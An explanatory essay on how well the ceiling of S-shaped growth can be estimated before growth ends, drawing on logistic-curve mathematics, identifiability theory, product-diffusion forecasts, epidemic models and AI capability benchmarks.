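# Can You Tell How Close a Growth Process Is to Its Limit While It Is Still Growing?

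## What it means to be near a ceiling

Populations, epidemics, sales of a new product and the performance of a technology often grow quickly at first, then slow down and level off. The ceiling is the level that such a quantity approaches but does not pass. People living through the growth usually want to know how far off the ceiling is. A quantity that has doubled five times may have only one doubling left, or it may have twenty, which would multiply it by about a million.

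A process that has doubled about five times may be close to its ceiling or far from it. Carlson (1913), in *Growth of Yeast*, recorded the amount of yeast in a culture every hour for 18 hours. It rose from 9.6 units to 350.7 in the first eight hours, slightly more than five doublings. It then took ten hours to reach its final amount of 661.8, less than one further doubling. Computer chips had much more growth left after a similar number of doublings. The Los Angeles Times (2015), in *Silicon Valley's foundation stone*, put the number of components on a chip in 1965 at about 60, after roughly yearly doubling since 1959, which makes between five and six doublings. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, expected that pace to hold for at least another ten years. *Better, Cheaper Chips*,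 a 2005 article in the Los Angeles Times, reports nine more doublings by 1975 and one about every 21 months after that, which adds about seventeen by 2005.

The early yeast figures give little sign that the culture was approaching its limit. Between hours four and five it grew by 68%, faster than in any hour since the first, yet by hour five it was only about two and a half doublings from that limit.

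### Exponential and S-shaped growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in equal periods of time. On an ordinary graph, the line starts almost flat and climbs more and more steeply. If each step up the vertical axis is a doubling, the line is straight. An exponential has no ceiling, and every part of it has the same shape apart from scale.

The logistic curve begins in nearly the same way. Its climb steepens until the middle, and from there the curve repeats its first half upside down, flattening out towards a horizontal line. Its equation is

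y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

where y is the present level, y′ is the amount of growth per unit of time, L is the ceiling and k is the proportional growth rate at the very start. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the equation reduces to y′ = ky, which is exponential growth. As y rises the bracket shrinks in a straight line. At a tenth of the ceiling the quantity still grows at 90% of its original proportional rate, at half the ceiling it grows at 50% of that rate, and close to the ceiling it hardly grows at all. The bracket is the equation's damping term, the part that slows growth down.

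Absolute growth behaves differently from proportional growth because it is a falling rate multiplied by a rising amount. On a logistic curve, it is proportional to y(1 − y/L), which is zero when y is 0 or L and greatest when y is L/2. The inflection point, where absolute growth is greatest, is therefore at half the ceiling. The yeast fits this well. Its largest hourly gain came between hours seven and eight, just as the amount passed half of its final level.

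Other curves have the same general shape without the symmetry. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) uses "sigmoid", the technical name for an S-curve, for any curve that starts near zero, grows faster and faster up to a single inflection point, and then grows more and more slowly towards a level L. The inflection point can be almost anywhere on the way up. On the Gompertz curve, a common alternative to the logistic, it comes at about 37% of the ceiling. Some S-curves stay exponential nearly to the top and then level off quickly. Even an observer who knows for certain that growth is at its fastest today needs to know which curve it follows, because the ceiling is twice the present level on a logistic curve and 2.7 times on a Gompertz curve.

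### Measuring the distance

The distance to a ceiling can mean the share of the limit L already reached, the number of doublings left, or the time left. A speaker can make the same point in the growth process sound early or late by choosing among these measures.

The doublings left are the number of times the present level must double to equal L. A logistic curve never reaches its ceiling, so the time left is measured to a chosen point just below it, here 99% of L. The ratio of the filled part to the empty part, y/(L − y), grows exponentially at the rate k along the whole curve. Going from 1% to 99% of the ceiling moves that ratio from 1:99 to 99:1, which takes a little over thirteen doublings of the ratio. Each of these takes as long as one doubling of the quantity itself in its earliest phase. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

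| Share of L reached | Doublings left | Time to 99% of L, in early doubling times | Proportional growth rate, as a share of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 16.6 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 6.6 | 13.3 | 99% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 9.8 | 90% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 6.6 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.5 | 10% |

At 1% of the ceiling, nearly all the growth in absolute terms is still to come, but only between six and seven doublings remain. A quantity that has been doubling every year will reach half its ceiling in less than seven years. At 50%, a single doubling remains, but only half the time needed to go from 1% to 99% has passed. The yeast spent more than half of its 18 hours on its last doubling.

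The historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965) that the bend from free to saturated growth in science takes about three doubling periods, however high the ceiling. On a logistic curve, three doubling periods carry a quantity from roughly a quarter of its ceiling to roughly three quarters. Someone who knows that the bend has begun can therefore estimate roughly when it will end, but the doubling time alone can't be used to predict when it will begin.

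### Ceilings of different things

A ceiling is always the limit of a stated quantity under stated conditions. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who estimated that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves, writes in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that using one requires a well-defined "species" that multiplies and a niche of finite size for it to fill. He considers a forecast good only while the kinds of events that shaped the past record continue. The ceiling of 661.8 applies to one yeast culture with one supply of food, and more food would have produced a different ceiling. Arguments about technology often go wrong because they involve at least four different ceilings, and a speaker can switch between them without noticing.

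A test has its own ceiling. No score can exceed 100%, so scores that approach it must flatten, whatever is happening to the ability being measured. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a post on the blogging platform Substack, observes that a logistic curve fits AI scores running from about 12% to about 94% better than an exponential one does. This is true of the scores, but any steadily growing ability would produce the same bend on a test with a maximum score. A test without a maximum score can also become too easy to measure further progress. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled human and reports the length at which a system succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that its set contained relatively few tasks that the latest systems could not do. By March, the estimate for one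 new system, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributed the width of that interval to a nearly saturated test. The ability had not levelled off. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported fast progress that was becoming harder to measure.

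A technique can also reach its limit while the thing people use it for keeps improving. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) gives the airspeed record as an example. He attributes its rise to three or four generations of engines, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each kind until further gains were small, and then a better kind replaced it. A forecaster in the propeller age might have estimated the top speed of propeller aircraft quite well and still have been badly wrong about how fast aircraft would one day fly. The same distinction applies to reports about AI. Stanford University's long-running AI100 study found that scaling is hitting limits, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. Scaling means building larger models and training them on more data with more computing power. It is one way to improve AI, and its limit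 becomes the limit of AI only if no other way takes over.

The whole sequence of techniques also has a ceiling, which may not be technical. In Alexander's account, the airspeed record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop the next kind of engine. Spacecraft returning through the atmosphere travel far faster, so the record is not a physical limit.

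Moore's article distinguishes a limit set by physics from one set by what is worth paying for. The yield of a chemical reaction often stops short of 100% because the reaction settles into thermodynamic equilibrium, a balance between the forward and backward reactions. For given ingredients at a given temperature and pressure, better equipment does not shift that balance. Moore saw no comparable barrier to the share of working devices a chip factory produces, and thought engineering effort alone could raise it as far as was worth paying for.

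The last three of these ceilings are nested, because a single technique cannot outdo the best in its sequence, and no sequence can exceed physical limits. Being close to one technique's limit therefore doesn't show how much further growth is possible with other techniques. Nor does being far from the physical limit guarantee that anyone will find, or pay for, a technique that reaches it. The ceiling of a test is set by whoever wrote it and can be lower than all the others.

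### Two claims about ceilings

People who argue about fast growth often cite the slogan that all exponentials become S-curves. They are right that no growth continues forever in a finite world. A review of Price's work in The New York Review of Books noted that, at the growth rate of the time, the country would have two scientists per person within a century, so that rate could not last. The slogan claims slightly more than this limit implies, since growth can also end in collapse or keep slowing without levelling off. But Alexander is right to grant that the slogan is "technically true", and he is also right that this settles very little.

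The slogan that no growth lasts forever gives neither a level nor a date. It was true of the yeast with one doubling to go, and it will be true of chips whenever their growth stops, after more than twenty doublings. An observer who has seen five doublings and accepts the slogan has no more reason than before to expect one more doubling rather than twenty. The slogan counts only against forecasts of endless growth, which few people make.

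The claim that growth is limited becomes a forecast only when someone adds a level or a date, and that addition needs its own evidence. For example, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that growth is limited and says the relevant question is when the curve for AI will flatten. The dispute is entirely about its answer, which is that the curve will flatten once AI reaches roughly the human level of knowledge, give or take a factor of ten.

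As early as 1965, Price estimated when the growth of science would break from its old pattern. By his count, scientific literature and manpower had doubled every 10 to 15 years for almost three centuries, growing nearly a millionfold, but had begun to fall behind that trend around 1950 in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries. He allowed three doubling periods, or 30 to 45 years, before the old pattern broke down. Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim, in an article excerpted by Digital Scholarship, later found that the output of scientific publications still seemed to be growing exponentially, and counted this against him. That is a little harsh, because Price's forecast was about the most developed countries, and he expected developing countries to keep the world total on its old course.

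The other, much bolder claim is that the distance to a ceiling can be known only once the limit has been reached. If "known" means known exactly, this is true of almost any forecast and not very interesting. A version more worth testing is that nothing observable beforehand narrows the range, so one more doubling and twenty more remain equally plausible until growth stops. That looks doubtful for some quantities. A disease cannot infect more people than there are, as Sandberg and colleagues point out, so total infections have an upper bound from the first day, although the epidemic may end far below it. For other quantities, even the end of growth may not reveal the limit. When a technology stops improving, it may have reached its final limit, or a successor may later resume the improvement, and the flat stretch looks the same in both cases.

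The mathematics of S-curves helps show how much the growth data can reveal by themselves, as do trials in which forecasters see only the earlier part of a finished record. Arguments from age rely only on how long the growth has lasted. To see what other knowledge can add, we can look at the histories of many technologies, limits that scientists can calculate without looking at the curve, and current measurements of AI.

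## What growth data can and cannot reveal in theory

Sandberg and colleagues trace the difficulty of forecasting S-curves to one equation. It covers growth whose speed depends only on the level already reached:

y′ = kH(y)y

Here k and L mean the same as in the logistic equation, and H(y) is any damping term that is 1 when y is close to zero and 0 at the ceiling, such as the logistic 1 − y/L. *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability* (2025) uses the same equation for population densities and calls H the crowding function.

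The shape of H depends on what slows the growth. Damping is logistic in an epidemic where everyone has the same number of contacts, drawn at random from the whole population. Once half the population has caught the disease, half of each infected person's contacts can no longer catch it, so the disease spreads at half its original proportional rate. Real people have unequal numbers of contacts, many of their friends know each other, and they change their behaviour during an epidemic, so the real H will have a different shape.

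Dividing both sides of the equation by y gives y′/y = kH(y). The left side is the proportional growth rate, which an observer can measure. These measurements give kH only at levels the quantity has already passed through. Near the bottom, H is almost 1, so the measurements there give k. The ceiling is the level at which H reaches zero, far above any early measurement. The inflection point, where H(y)y is greatest, also lies ahead. To estimate either, the observer has to extend kH beyond the data, and the result depends on how much the early part of H implies about the rest.

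### When even perfect data are not enough

The early part of H may imply nothing about the rest. Sandberg and colleagues give the example H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2y/L. When y is below half the ceiling L, H is 1 and growth is exactly exponential. Above that, H falls in a straight line to zero at L.

Suppose two quantities follow this rule, both starting at 1 with k = 1, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. They grow identically until they reach 50, where the first begins to slow. By the time the second begins to slow, at 500, the first is at 99. An observer who had taken infinitely many error-free readings of one of them up to 49 still could not tell whether it had about one doubling left or more than four.

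A quantity is identifiable if the available data could in principle fix its value. On these curves, the ceiling is unidentifiable from any data below L/2. Passing the inflection point does not always make it identifiable either. In another example from the same paper, several curves are identical up to an inflection point at 0.5, after which H falls at a different speed on each, giving ceilings of 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67. Other curves in the paper share an inflection point and a ceiling but approach the ceiling at very different speeds, so even someone who knows the ceiling may not know how much time is left.

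Perfect early data fix the ceiling if H belongs to a suitable family of real-analytic functions, a large class of smooth functions for which any short stretch determines the whole function. A damping term with a kink falls outside this class and may look contrived, but whether a real process is analytic depends on its causes. If something that played no part in the early growth later starts to slow it down, the early data contain no trace of it.

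This can happen in tumour spheroids, small balls of cancer cells that biologists grow in the laboratory. Browning and Simpson (2023), in *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, describe a standard spheroid model that they had earlier checked against experiments. In the model, nutrients diffuse in from outside. While the ball is small, enough nutrients reach the centre for every cell to divide at full speed, and growth is exactly exponential. With the values they use, this phase lasts until the radius reaches 120 micrometres, when cells at the centre stop dividing. Cells there begin to die when the radius reaches 150 micrometres, and the ball stops growing at about 320.

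From a starting radius of 10 micrometres, the ball's volume doubles almost eleven times before growth begins to slow, and then about four more times. The final size depends partly on how fast dead material disappears from the core. Before a dead core forms, that rate has no effect on the ball's size, so earlier size measurements cannot reveal it.

Growth data may also fail to reveal the limit when growth starts in an unusual part of a population. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two contagions in a population made up of group A, with 10% of the people, and group B, with 90%. In the first, 30% of group A and 80% of group B are immune, and everyone who catches the disease becomes infectious after one day. In the second, 10% of group A and nobody in group B is immune, but people in group B who catch the disease take ten days to become infectious. The case counts match for about 18 days, so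 any forecast based on them alone would be the same for both simulations during that time. The counts then separate sharply. At most 25% of people can ever catch the disease in the first simulation, against 99% in the second.

New products may pose the same problem. The usual account of how they spread divides buyers into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. The ceiling is the total number of buyers in all five groups, but early sales come only from the first two. If the later groups decide differently, it is hard to predict from early sales how many of them will buy.

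### When the form is known but the readings contain errors

This problem disappears if the observer already knows that the curve is logistic. A logistic curve has three unknowns, k, L and the starting level, and three perfect readings at different times determine all of them. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* shows that perfect case counts also determine the final size of an epidemic that follows a generalised logistic curve, which has an additional unknown exponent.

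Very small errors are enough to spoil this calculation. A logistic curve with k = 1 and a ceiling of 100 has levels of 1, 2.67 and 6.95 at times 0, 1 and 2. The table gives the ceiling an observer would calculate if only the third reading contained an error.

| Error in the third reading | Calculated ceiling |
|---|---|
| 3% too low | 48 |
| 1% too low | 73 |
| None | 100 |
| 1% too high | 156 |
| 2% too high | 347 |
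| 3% too high | No ceiling |

In the last row the three readings rise slightly faster than an exponential, so no logistic curve with a ceiling passes through them.

More readings help less than one might expect, because a change in one unknown can make up for a change in another. If two logistic curves start at 1 with a growth rate k of 1 and have ceilings of 100 and 1,000, the first is at about 9.25 when the second reaches 10. Reasonably careful measurements should detect that 7.5% gap, but the observer does not know k. If k is 3.7% higher for the curve with the lower ceiling, both curves reach 10 at the same time and are never more than about 2.3% apart before then. Lowering that curve's starting level by about 1% as well roughly halves the largest gap. Errors of one or two per cent can therefore hide a tenfold difference between ceilings, even after more than three doublings.

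Plotting growth rates against levels shows where the difficulty comes from. For a logistic curve,

y′/y = k − (k/L)y

which is a straight line. It starts at k and falls to zero at y = L, so estimating the ceiling means extending the line until it meets the horizontal axis. At 5% of the ceiling the true growth rate is 0.95k, and at 10% it is 0.90k. Suppose that each measured rate has a typical error of 5% of k. That is about what an observer gets from readings one doubling time apart, each accurate to 2.5%.

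The typical error in the difference between the two rates is then about 0.07k, more than the true difference of 0.05k. If the first rate is 0.05k too low and the second is correct, the line is flat, as it would be for exponential growth with no ceiling. If the first is 0.05k too high and the second 0.05k too low, the line is three times too steep and reaches zero at 38% of the true ceiling. Errors of ordinary size can therefore produce estimates ranging from a ceiling less than four times the present level to no ceiling at all.

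Reducing the typical error to half the true difference, which is about the usual standard for saying that growth has slowed at all, takes eight independent measurements at each of the two levels. At 1% and 2% of the ceiling, it takes 200 at each level. But one measurement at 5% of the ceiling and one at 50%, with the same errors as before, locate the ceiling to within about 12%.

These calculations assume that the errors are independent and mostly moderate. Taking more readings does not remove an error that affects many of them in the same way. Rare but very large errors can also greatly increase the number of readings needed. Sandberg and colleagues cite a comparison in which 30 observations are enough to stabilise an average when errors follow a bell curve, while a distribution with a heavy tail of extreme values needs about 100 billion for the same precision.

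*Think before you fit* (2025), a review of models in biology, distinguishes between what can be learned in principle and what can be learned in practice. The limit of logistic growth can in principle be learned from the first few readings, but an observer with ordinary measurements has to wait until the growth rate has clearly fallen.

### Where the information is

Fisher information measures how precisely data can fix an unknown value, such as the ceiling L. Each possible value of L would make the readings more or less probable. If that probability drops steeply on either side of the best value, the data contain a lot of information about L. If it hardly changes, many ceilings explain the readings about equally well. *The Role of Bifurcations in Parameter Estimation* (2026) describes the two cases as a peaked and a flat surface.

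A single reading contains more information about an unknown value when a slight change in that value moves the predicted reading further. If random errors have a fixed size, the information is proportional to the square of that movement. Banks, Dediu and Ernstberger (2007) worked out these movements for the logistic curve in *Sensitivity Functions and Their Uses in Inverse Problems*. Once growth is well under way, a small change in the ceiling L moves the curve by roughly (y/L)² times that change, where y is the current level. Raising L by one unit therefore raises the curve by about 0.01 units at a tenth of the ceiling, 0.25 at half and 0.81 at nine tenths. With fixed-size errors, one reading at half the ceiling contains roughly 625 times as much information about L as one at a tenth. If errors grow in proportion to the level, it contains about 25 times as much.

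A small change in k moves the curve by an amount proportional to ty(1 − y/L), where t is the time since the start. This amount grows during the early phase and shrinks towards zero near the ceiling, because a quantity that has almost stopped growing is at nearly the same level whether it got there quickly or slowly. Daly, Gavaghan and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern in *Supplementary Algorithms and Figures from Inference-based assessment of parameter identifiability*. On a logistic curve followed from time 0 to time 30, readings up to time 10 were sensitive to k and largely insensitive to L, and the reverse was true from time 20. Broadly, data help to estimate k before the inflection point and L after it.

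The division is less clear when all three values are unknown, because early on a higher starting level looks much like faster growth. In Banks and colleagues' example, the inflection point comes shortly after time 7. Readings are most informative about the growth rate between times 7 and 11, and about the ceiling from time 12 onwards, when the curve has already reached 96% of that level. In their simulated fits to the earliest data, the estimated growth rate was almost right, but estimates of the ceiling ranged from 10.7 to 34.2, against a true value of 17.5.

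For several unknowns, Fisher information is a matrix, a square table of numbers. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) proves that the unknowns are identifiable in practice exactly when this matrix has an inverse. The matrix has no inverse if some combination of small changes to the unknowns leaves all the predicted readings the same. Early on a logistic curve, raising k while lowering L barely changes the predicted readings, as the two curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 show.

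The reverse problem arises near the ceiling. *Cotangent-lift inference of stochastic microbial dynamics* (2026) considers microbial populations that fluctuate around their ceiling. A record of how often the population was at each level, however long, determines the ceiling but contains no information about the growth rate. Learning the growth rate requires knowing the order of the readings, which shows how quickly the population returns after a disturbance.

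### What could reveal a ceiling early

Knowing the form of H helps most, because it connects the part the data cover with the part they do not. That knowledge has to come from understanding what slows the growth. If people mixed at random and were all equally easy to infect, an epidemiologist could justify logistic damping before seeing a single case. Errors in the readings would still matter, but infinitely many good readings would then give the right ceiling, which they cannot do for the kinked curve.

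Independent knowledge of k also helps. In the example with ceilings of 100 and 1,000, the two curves are hard to tell apart because a slightly higher k makes up for a lower ceiling. An observer who already knew k would see most of the 7.5% gap. But the benefit can be modest. When Sandberg and colleagues simulated five noisy readings from a curve with a ceiling of 1, knowing k moved their average estimate of the ceiling from 0.88 to 1.04, but individual estimates were slightly more scattered.

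If absolute growth, H(y)y, is symmetrical, as it is for the logistic, the ceiling is twice the level at the inflection point. But the inflection point is hard to locate because growth changes very little around it. On a logistic curve, absolute growth at 40% and at 60% of the ceiling is only 4% below its peak. An observer who cannot detect a difference that small could place the inflection point anywhere in that range, and would then estimate the ceiling at between 80% and 120% of its true value. That is a respectable estimate, but it comes when only about one doubling is left.

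If the form of the curve is known, an observer can take very precise measurements instead of waiting for more growth. Measurements taken earlier on the curve must be much more precise. Detecting the slowdown between 5% and 10% of a logistic ceiling, with one growth-rate measurement at each level, requires errors below about 1.8% of k. Between 0.1% and 0.2% of the ceiling, the errors must be below about 0.035% of k. Few records of sales, epidemics or technical performance are close to that accurate.

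*Think before you fit* also recommends measuring the cause of the damping directly, instead of through its effect on total size. In a spheroid, falling nutrient levels at the centre would indicate that growth is about to slow, which size alone does not. Biologists can already use fluorescent markers to see when cells at the centre have stopped dividing.

### Assuming that the curve is logistic

A forecaster might choose the logistic curve because it is simple, with few unknowns, and describes many finished records well. The fit usually gives both a ceiling and a margin of error, but that margin covers only errors in the readings. It doesn't include the possibility that H has another shape, which may be a much larger source of uncertainty.

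This can make the ceiling look much too far away. Suppose an analyst knows k and measures growth on the kinked curve, whose ceiling is 100. If the analyst assumes logistic growth and finds that the growth rate at level 49 is still within 1% of k, they will conclude that the ceiling is at least 4,900. Better measurements would make the error worse, because they would show that the growth rate is even closer to k, which would raise the supposed minimum.

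The same assumption can also lead an analyst to predict a ceiling that doesn't exist. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) describes a growth model, commonly used for epidemics, in which y′ = ky^p. When p is below 1, proportional growth keeps falling as the level rises, but the total grows without limit. With p = 0.9, the proportional growth rate at level 10 is 79% of the rate at level 1. A logistic curve requires this rate to fall in a straight line as the level rises. The line through these two rates reaches zero at about level 45, so the analyst would wrongly place a ceiling between two and three doublings above level 10.

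Sandberg and colleagues call the result of such fits "spurious certainty". If the early data contain little information about the ceiling, choosing a curve with an easily calculated ceiling does not add more. Extending an exponential has the same weakness, because it assumes H will stay at 1.

A close fit does not show that the logistic is the right choice either. Browning and Simpson fitted a logistic curve to 21 days of error-free radii from their spheroid model, a period that included the levelling-off. The curve accounted for 99.8% of the variation and put the final radius at 316 micrometres, against a true value of 320, but it overstated the growth rate by 21%. A version of the Gompertz curve that begins with a stretch of exact exponential growth gave close estimates of both. When the readings contained errors of a realistic size, Browning and Simpson could not separate these two curves,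 or most of the others they tried, using a standard score for comparing models, even with the whole record, which contains much more information than the first few days alone.

Fitting the wrong curve caused little error in the estimated final radius because the data already showed where growth ended. Early in growth, the estimate depends mostly on which curve the forecaster chooses. The forecaster also has to choose which quantity the curve describes. Modellers usually apply the logistic curve to a spheroid's volume, but Browning and Simpson found that it suited the radius better, and the volume does not follow a logistic curve if the radius does.

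A logistic forecast can still be justified when there is good reason to expect logistic damping, and it is as strong as that reason. Without such a reason, it makes sense to fit several forms that match the early data and report the range of their ceilings. For the kinked curve at level 49, that range would run from 100 to no ceiling.

### Why acceleration does not show that the ceiling is far

Increasing absolute growth shows only that the inflection point lies ahead, though people often take it as a sign that the limit is far off. On a logistic curve, the inflection point is at half the ceiling, so increasing growth guarantees only one more doubling, and even that guarantee depends on the form of the curve. In a family of curves that Browning and Simpson also use, H(y) is 1 − (y/L)^β, and a larger β delays the damping. With β = 10, the inflection point comes at 79% of the ceiling, so absolute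 growth can still be increasing when only about a third of a doubling remains.

A rise in the proportional growth rate is more surprising, because it cannot happen while k is constant and H only falls. It may come from an error in the readings, like the third reading that was 3% too high. Otherwise, something has changed the process. Warming a yeast culture, for example, can make it grow faster without adding any food. If k rises and L stays the same, growth gets close to its limit sooner. On a logistic curve, doubling k halves the time left. The change may also have raised L, but faster growth alone does not show this.

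*Trying to fit a logistic curve* rightly calls it naive to assume that exponential growth will go on forever, even when the data are statistically indistinguishable from an exponential. Steady exponential growth does rule out some nearby ceilings, but how much it rules out depends on H. Suppose the proportional growth rate is still at least 90% of its starting value. On a logistic curve, the ceiling must then be at least ten times the present level, more than three doublings away. On the kinked curve, it need only be 1.8 times the present level, less than one doubling away. If the observer knows nothing about the shape of H, the ceiling could be just above the present level.

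## Tests on data cut off before the end

Forecasters can test their methods on a growth process whose final level they already know. They fit a curve to only the readings from before a chosen cutoff and compare its ceiling with the true one. If they generate the readings from a logistic curve and then fit a logistic curve, the fitted curve has the right form, so any mistake comes from errors in the readings or from the fitting method. With real records of sales or infections, the curve may also have the wrong form.

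### Simulated curves

Sandberg and colleagues simulated five readings from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, with the last reading taken when the curve had reached 27% of the ceiling. Each reading had a typical error of 0.05, which is larger than the true level at the first three readings. Over 500 trials, knowing k moved the average estimate of the ceiling from 0.88 to 1.04.

The averages are close to 1 even though the data stop almost two doublings short of the ceiling, but we can learn little from them about what the readings contributed. The method was Bayesian, which means that it started with a probability for each possible ceiling and revised those probabilities using the readings. Sandberg and colleagues started with every ceiling between 0 and 2 equally likely. The average of that range is 1, the true ceiling, so a forecaster who ignored the readings and guessed that average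 would have been exactly right every time. Sandberg and colleagues also warn that the uncertainty in any single trial is far larger than the averages suggest.

*Trying to fit a logistic curve* describes a test without this help. The test used the same curve and typical error, but with 16 readings at random times and a standard fitting program. The plan was to repeat each fit 1,000 times and record the range of estimated ceilings.

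| Readings extend to | Range of fitted ceilings (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 12% of the ceiling | Fitting failed |
| 50% of the ceiling | Fitting failed |
| 88% of the ceiling | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| 95% of the ceiling | 0.90 to 1.18 |

Where the fitting worked, adding readings narrowed the range, but it did not make the failed fits work. A reader reported in a comment under the post that a Bayesian method, applied to 10,000 readings from the earliest stretch, determined the growth rate to within about 10% but left the ceiling poorly determined.

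A much larger set of simulations, with about 35,000 fits by Modis and Alain Debecker, gave more encouraging results. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each reading is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling is below 20% with 90% confidence. In his 2007 article, Modis puts the confidence at 95% for nearly the same case.

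The two sets of results differ partly because of the size of the errors. In the blog post, an error of 0.05 is more than seven times the true level at the start of the curve, so the early readings are nearly useless. Readings accurate to 10% of the current level contain far more information about early growth. Modis's figure is probably a fair guide for an observer who knows that the curve is logistic and has good data up to the halfway point, when only one doubling remains.

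### Why estimates stay close to the present

Sandberg and colleagues also simulated an infection spreading through a population and fitted a new logistic curve at successive times. The true inflection point came at about time 20. Until then, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the time of the forecast, so someone relying on these fits would have repeatedly predicted that growth was about to start slowing.

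This happens because the data rule out an early inflection point much more firmly than a late one. If the inflection point were well in the past, growth would already have slowed visibly. Before the inflection point, a curve that will bend soon looks nearly the same as one that will bend much later, so a few slightly low readings are enough to make an imminent bend fit best. Slightly high readings produce a fit with a very distant ceiling or none, which a forecaster is likely to discard as a failure. Modis writes that fitted S-curves level off as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that larger errors in the data make this bias worse.

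If a logistic curve's inflection point is at the present date, its ceiling is twice the present level. Sandberg and colleagues say that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards that value. They point out that someone who knew only the present level could reasonably guess the same, since a standard assumption about quantities of unknown scale leads to that answer. But that person would have guessed one more doubling both for the yeast, which had one left, and for computer chips, which had many. A forecaster who gets this answer from a fit may think it came from the data when it came mostly from the method.

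### Sales of new products

Marketing researchers have tested fitted ceilings on many real records. Most use the Bass model, named after Frank Bass, who published it in 1969. In the notation used so far, it is

y′ = (a + by/L)(L − y)

where y is the number of people who have bought the product, L is the number who ever will, a is their tendency to buy unprompted and b is their tendency to copy earlier buyers. If a is zero, this is the logistic equation with k = b.

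In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) noted that the estimated ceiling in published studies is often close to the number of buyers at the last observation. They fitted the Bass model to the earlier data for 12 innovations, then refitted it as they added later observations. On average, when the observed number of buyers rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%. If the earlier fits had found the true ceiling, the estimate would have stayed the same.

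This drift could come from using the wrong model, for example one that ignores a growing population or falling prices. To check, Van den Bulte and Lilien generated data from the Bass model itself, so that the model was correct. The estimates still drifted by about the same amount. Errors in the readings, a small number of readings and a record that stops short of the ceiling are therefore enough to cause the drift. They found that in conditions typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling can be 20% too low and the estimated tendency to copy 30% too high.

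The estimated ceiling can drift down as well as up. In an appendix to *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, Bemmaor and Lee (2001) list Bass estimates for 12 records, each cut off at several dates. Between the first and last of these dates, the estimated ceiling rose in seven records and fell in five. For CT scanners it rose from 29.5% of possible adopters to 40.9%, and for ultrasound it fell from 100% to 80.1%. The estimates moved this much even though every fit included data from after the peak in new adoptions, which is the inflection point of the total. Bemmaor and Lee found that the direction of the drift depends on the skew of the curve, meaning whether adoption slows down more gradually or more abruptly than it built up.

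If the Bass curve has the wrong skew, a more flexible curve may fit better but may not forecast better. Bemmaor and Lee tested one that includes the Bass model as a special case. It fit the observed data better, with an average error of 2.27 against 3.09 for the Bass model. It also forecast slightly better one period ahead, but three periods ahead its average error was 7.51 against 6.43. That worse average comes almost entirely from one of the two records for corn, and the flexible curve was closer in six of the nine records with forecasts that far ahead. Van den Bulte and Lilien found clearer evidence against adding flexibility, because their estimates for six innovations drifted more when they made the model more flexible.

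Choosing the right curve from the data is also difficult. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, sorted 29 models from the literature into three classes by when the inflection point comes, then tested them on simulated data. They concluded that the fit to past data was an inadequate guide to which model had produced the data. Identifying the right class was easier than identifying the best model, and knowing the class alone would help to estimate the ceiling. The averaged forecasts of several models also tended to be more accurate than those of individual models.

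Meade and Islam (2001) concluded in their review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, that a forecast with a fixed ceiling estimated from the data is hard to beat. That is a comparison with other forecasting methods, though, and even the best available method can have large errors. In *Peak sales time prediction in new product sales*, Krishnan, Feng and Jain (2023) reviewed earlier work and found that researchers had usually tested these models on forecasts one period ahead. A model can do well on that test with a badly wrong ceiling, because the next reading depends mostly on the current level and growth rate.

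Krishnan and colleagues also recount the best-known success. In 1966, with three years of sales figures for colour televisions, Bass forecast that sales would peak in 1968 at 6.7 million sets. Sales did peak that year, at a slightly lower level, while manufacturers had built capacity for 14 million picture tubes. The forecast was useful, but a method that tends to predict an imminent peak will be right whenever the peak is imminent. Luck may also have helped, because when Bemmaor and Lee fitted the same model to at least 12 years of data on colour televisions, the model's peak came more than two years too late.

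### Epidemics

Epidemics are a harder test because people and governments react to the growth as it happens. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to the number of active COVID-19 cases in Spain up to 29 March 2020. Schools had closed on 11 March, a strict lockdown had followed three days later, and growth was already slowing.

In their model, healthy people enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another. Confinement bends the curve towards a new constant growth rate, which may be negative or positive. If it is negative, cases peak and then decline. If it is positive, cases keep growing exponentially, but more slowly, until the disease begins to run out of people to infect. The curve bends in both cases, so a bend does not show that a peak is coming.

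Small differences in parameter values determine whether cases peak or keep growing. With typical values from the fit to Spanish data, cases double every 1.7 days at first and eventually every 31 days, without peaking. These values imply that 0.7% of confined people leave confinement each day. If 0.3% left instead, cases would peak and decline.

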